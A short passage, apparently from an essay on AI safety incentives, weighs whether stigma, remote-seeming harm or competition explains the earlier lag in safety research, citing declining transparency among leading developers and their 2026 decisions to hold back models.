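The jump in safety papers after 2023 does not show whether the first explanation or stigma better accounts for the earlier lag. Powerful chatbots and public warnings by famous scientists arrived at about the same time, so either could have persuaded researchers to switch to safety. Career incentives could then have sustained the growth as safety papers became easier to publish.

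The predictions about companies differ more sharply. Developers should become more careful as their models grow stronger if they neglected safety because harm seemed remote, but less careful if they neglected it because of competition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems were also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. This fits the competition explanation, but a company might also keep such details secret to prevent misuse.

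Anthropic and OpenAI were both among the leaders when they held back models in 2026, and a leader can wait longer than a company that is behind. Delaying an unsafe model would be a harder test for a developer that a rival has just overtaken.
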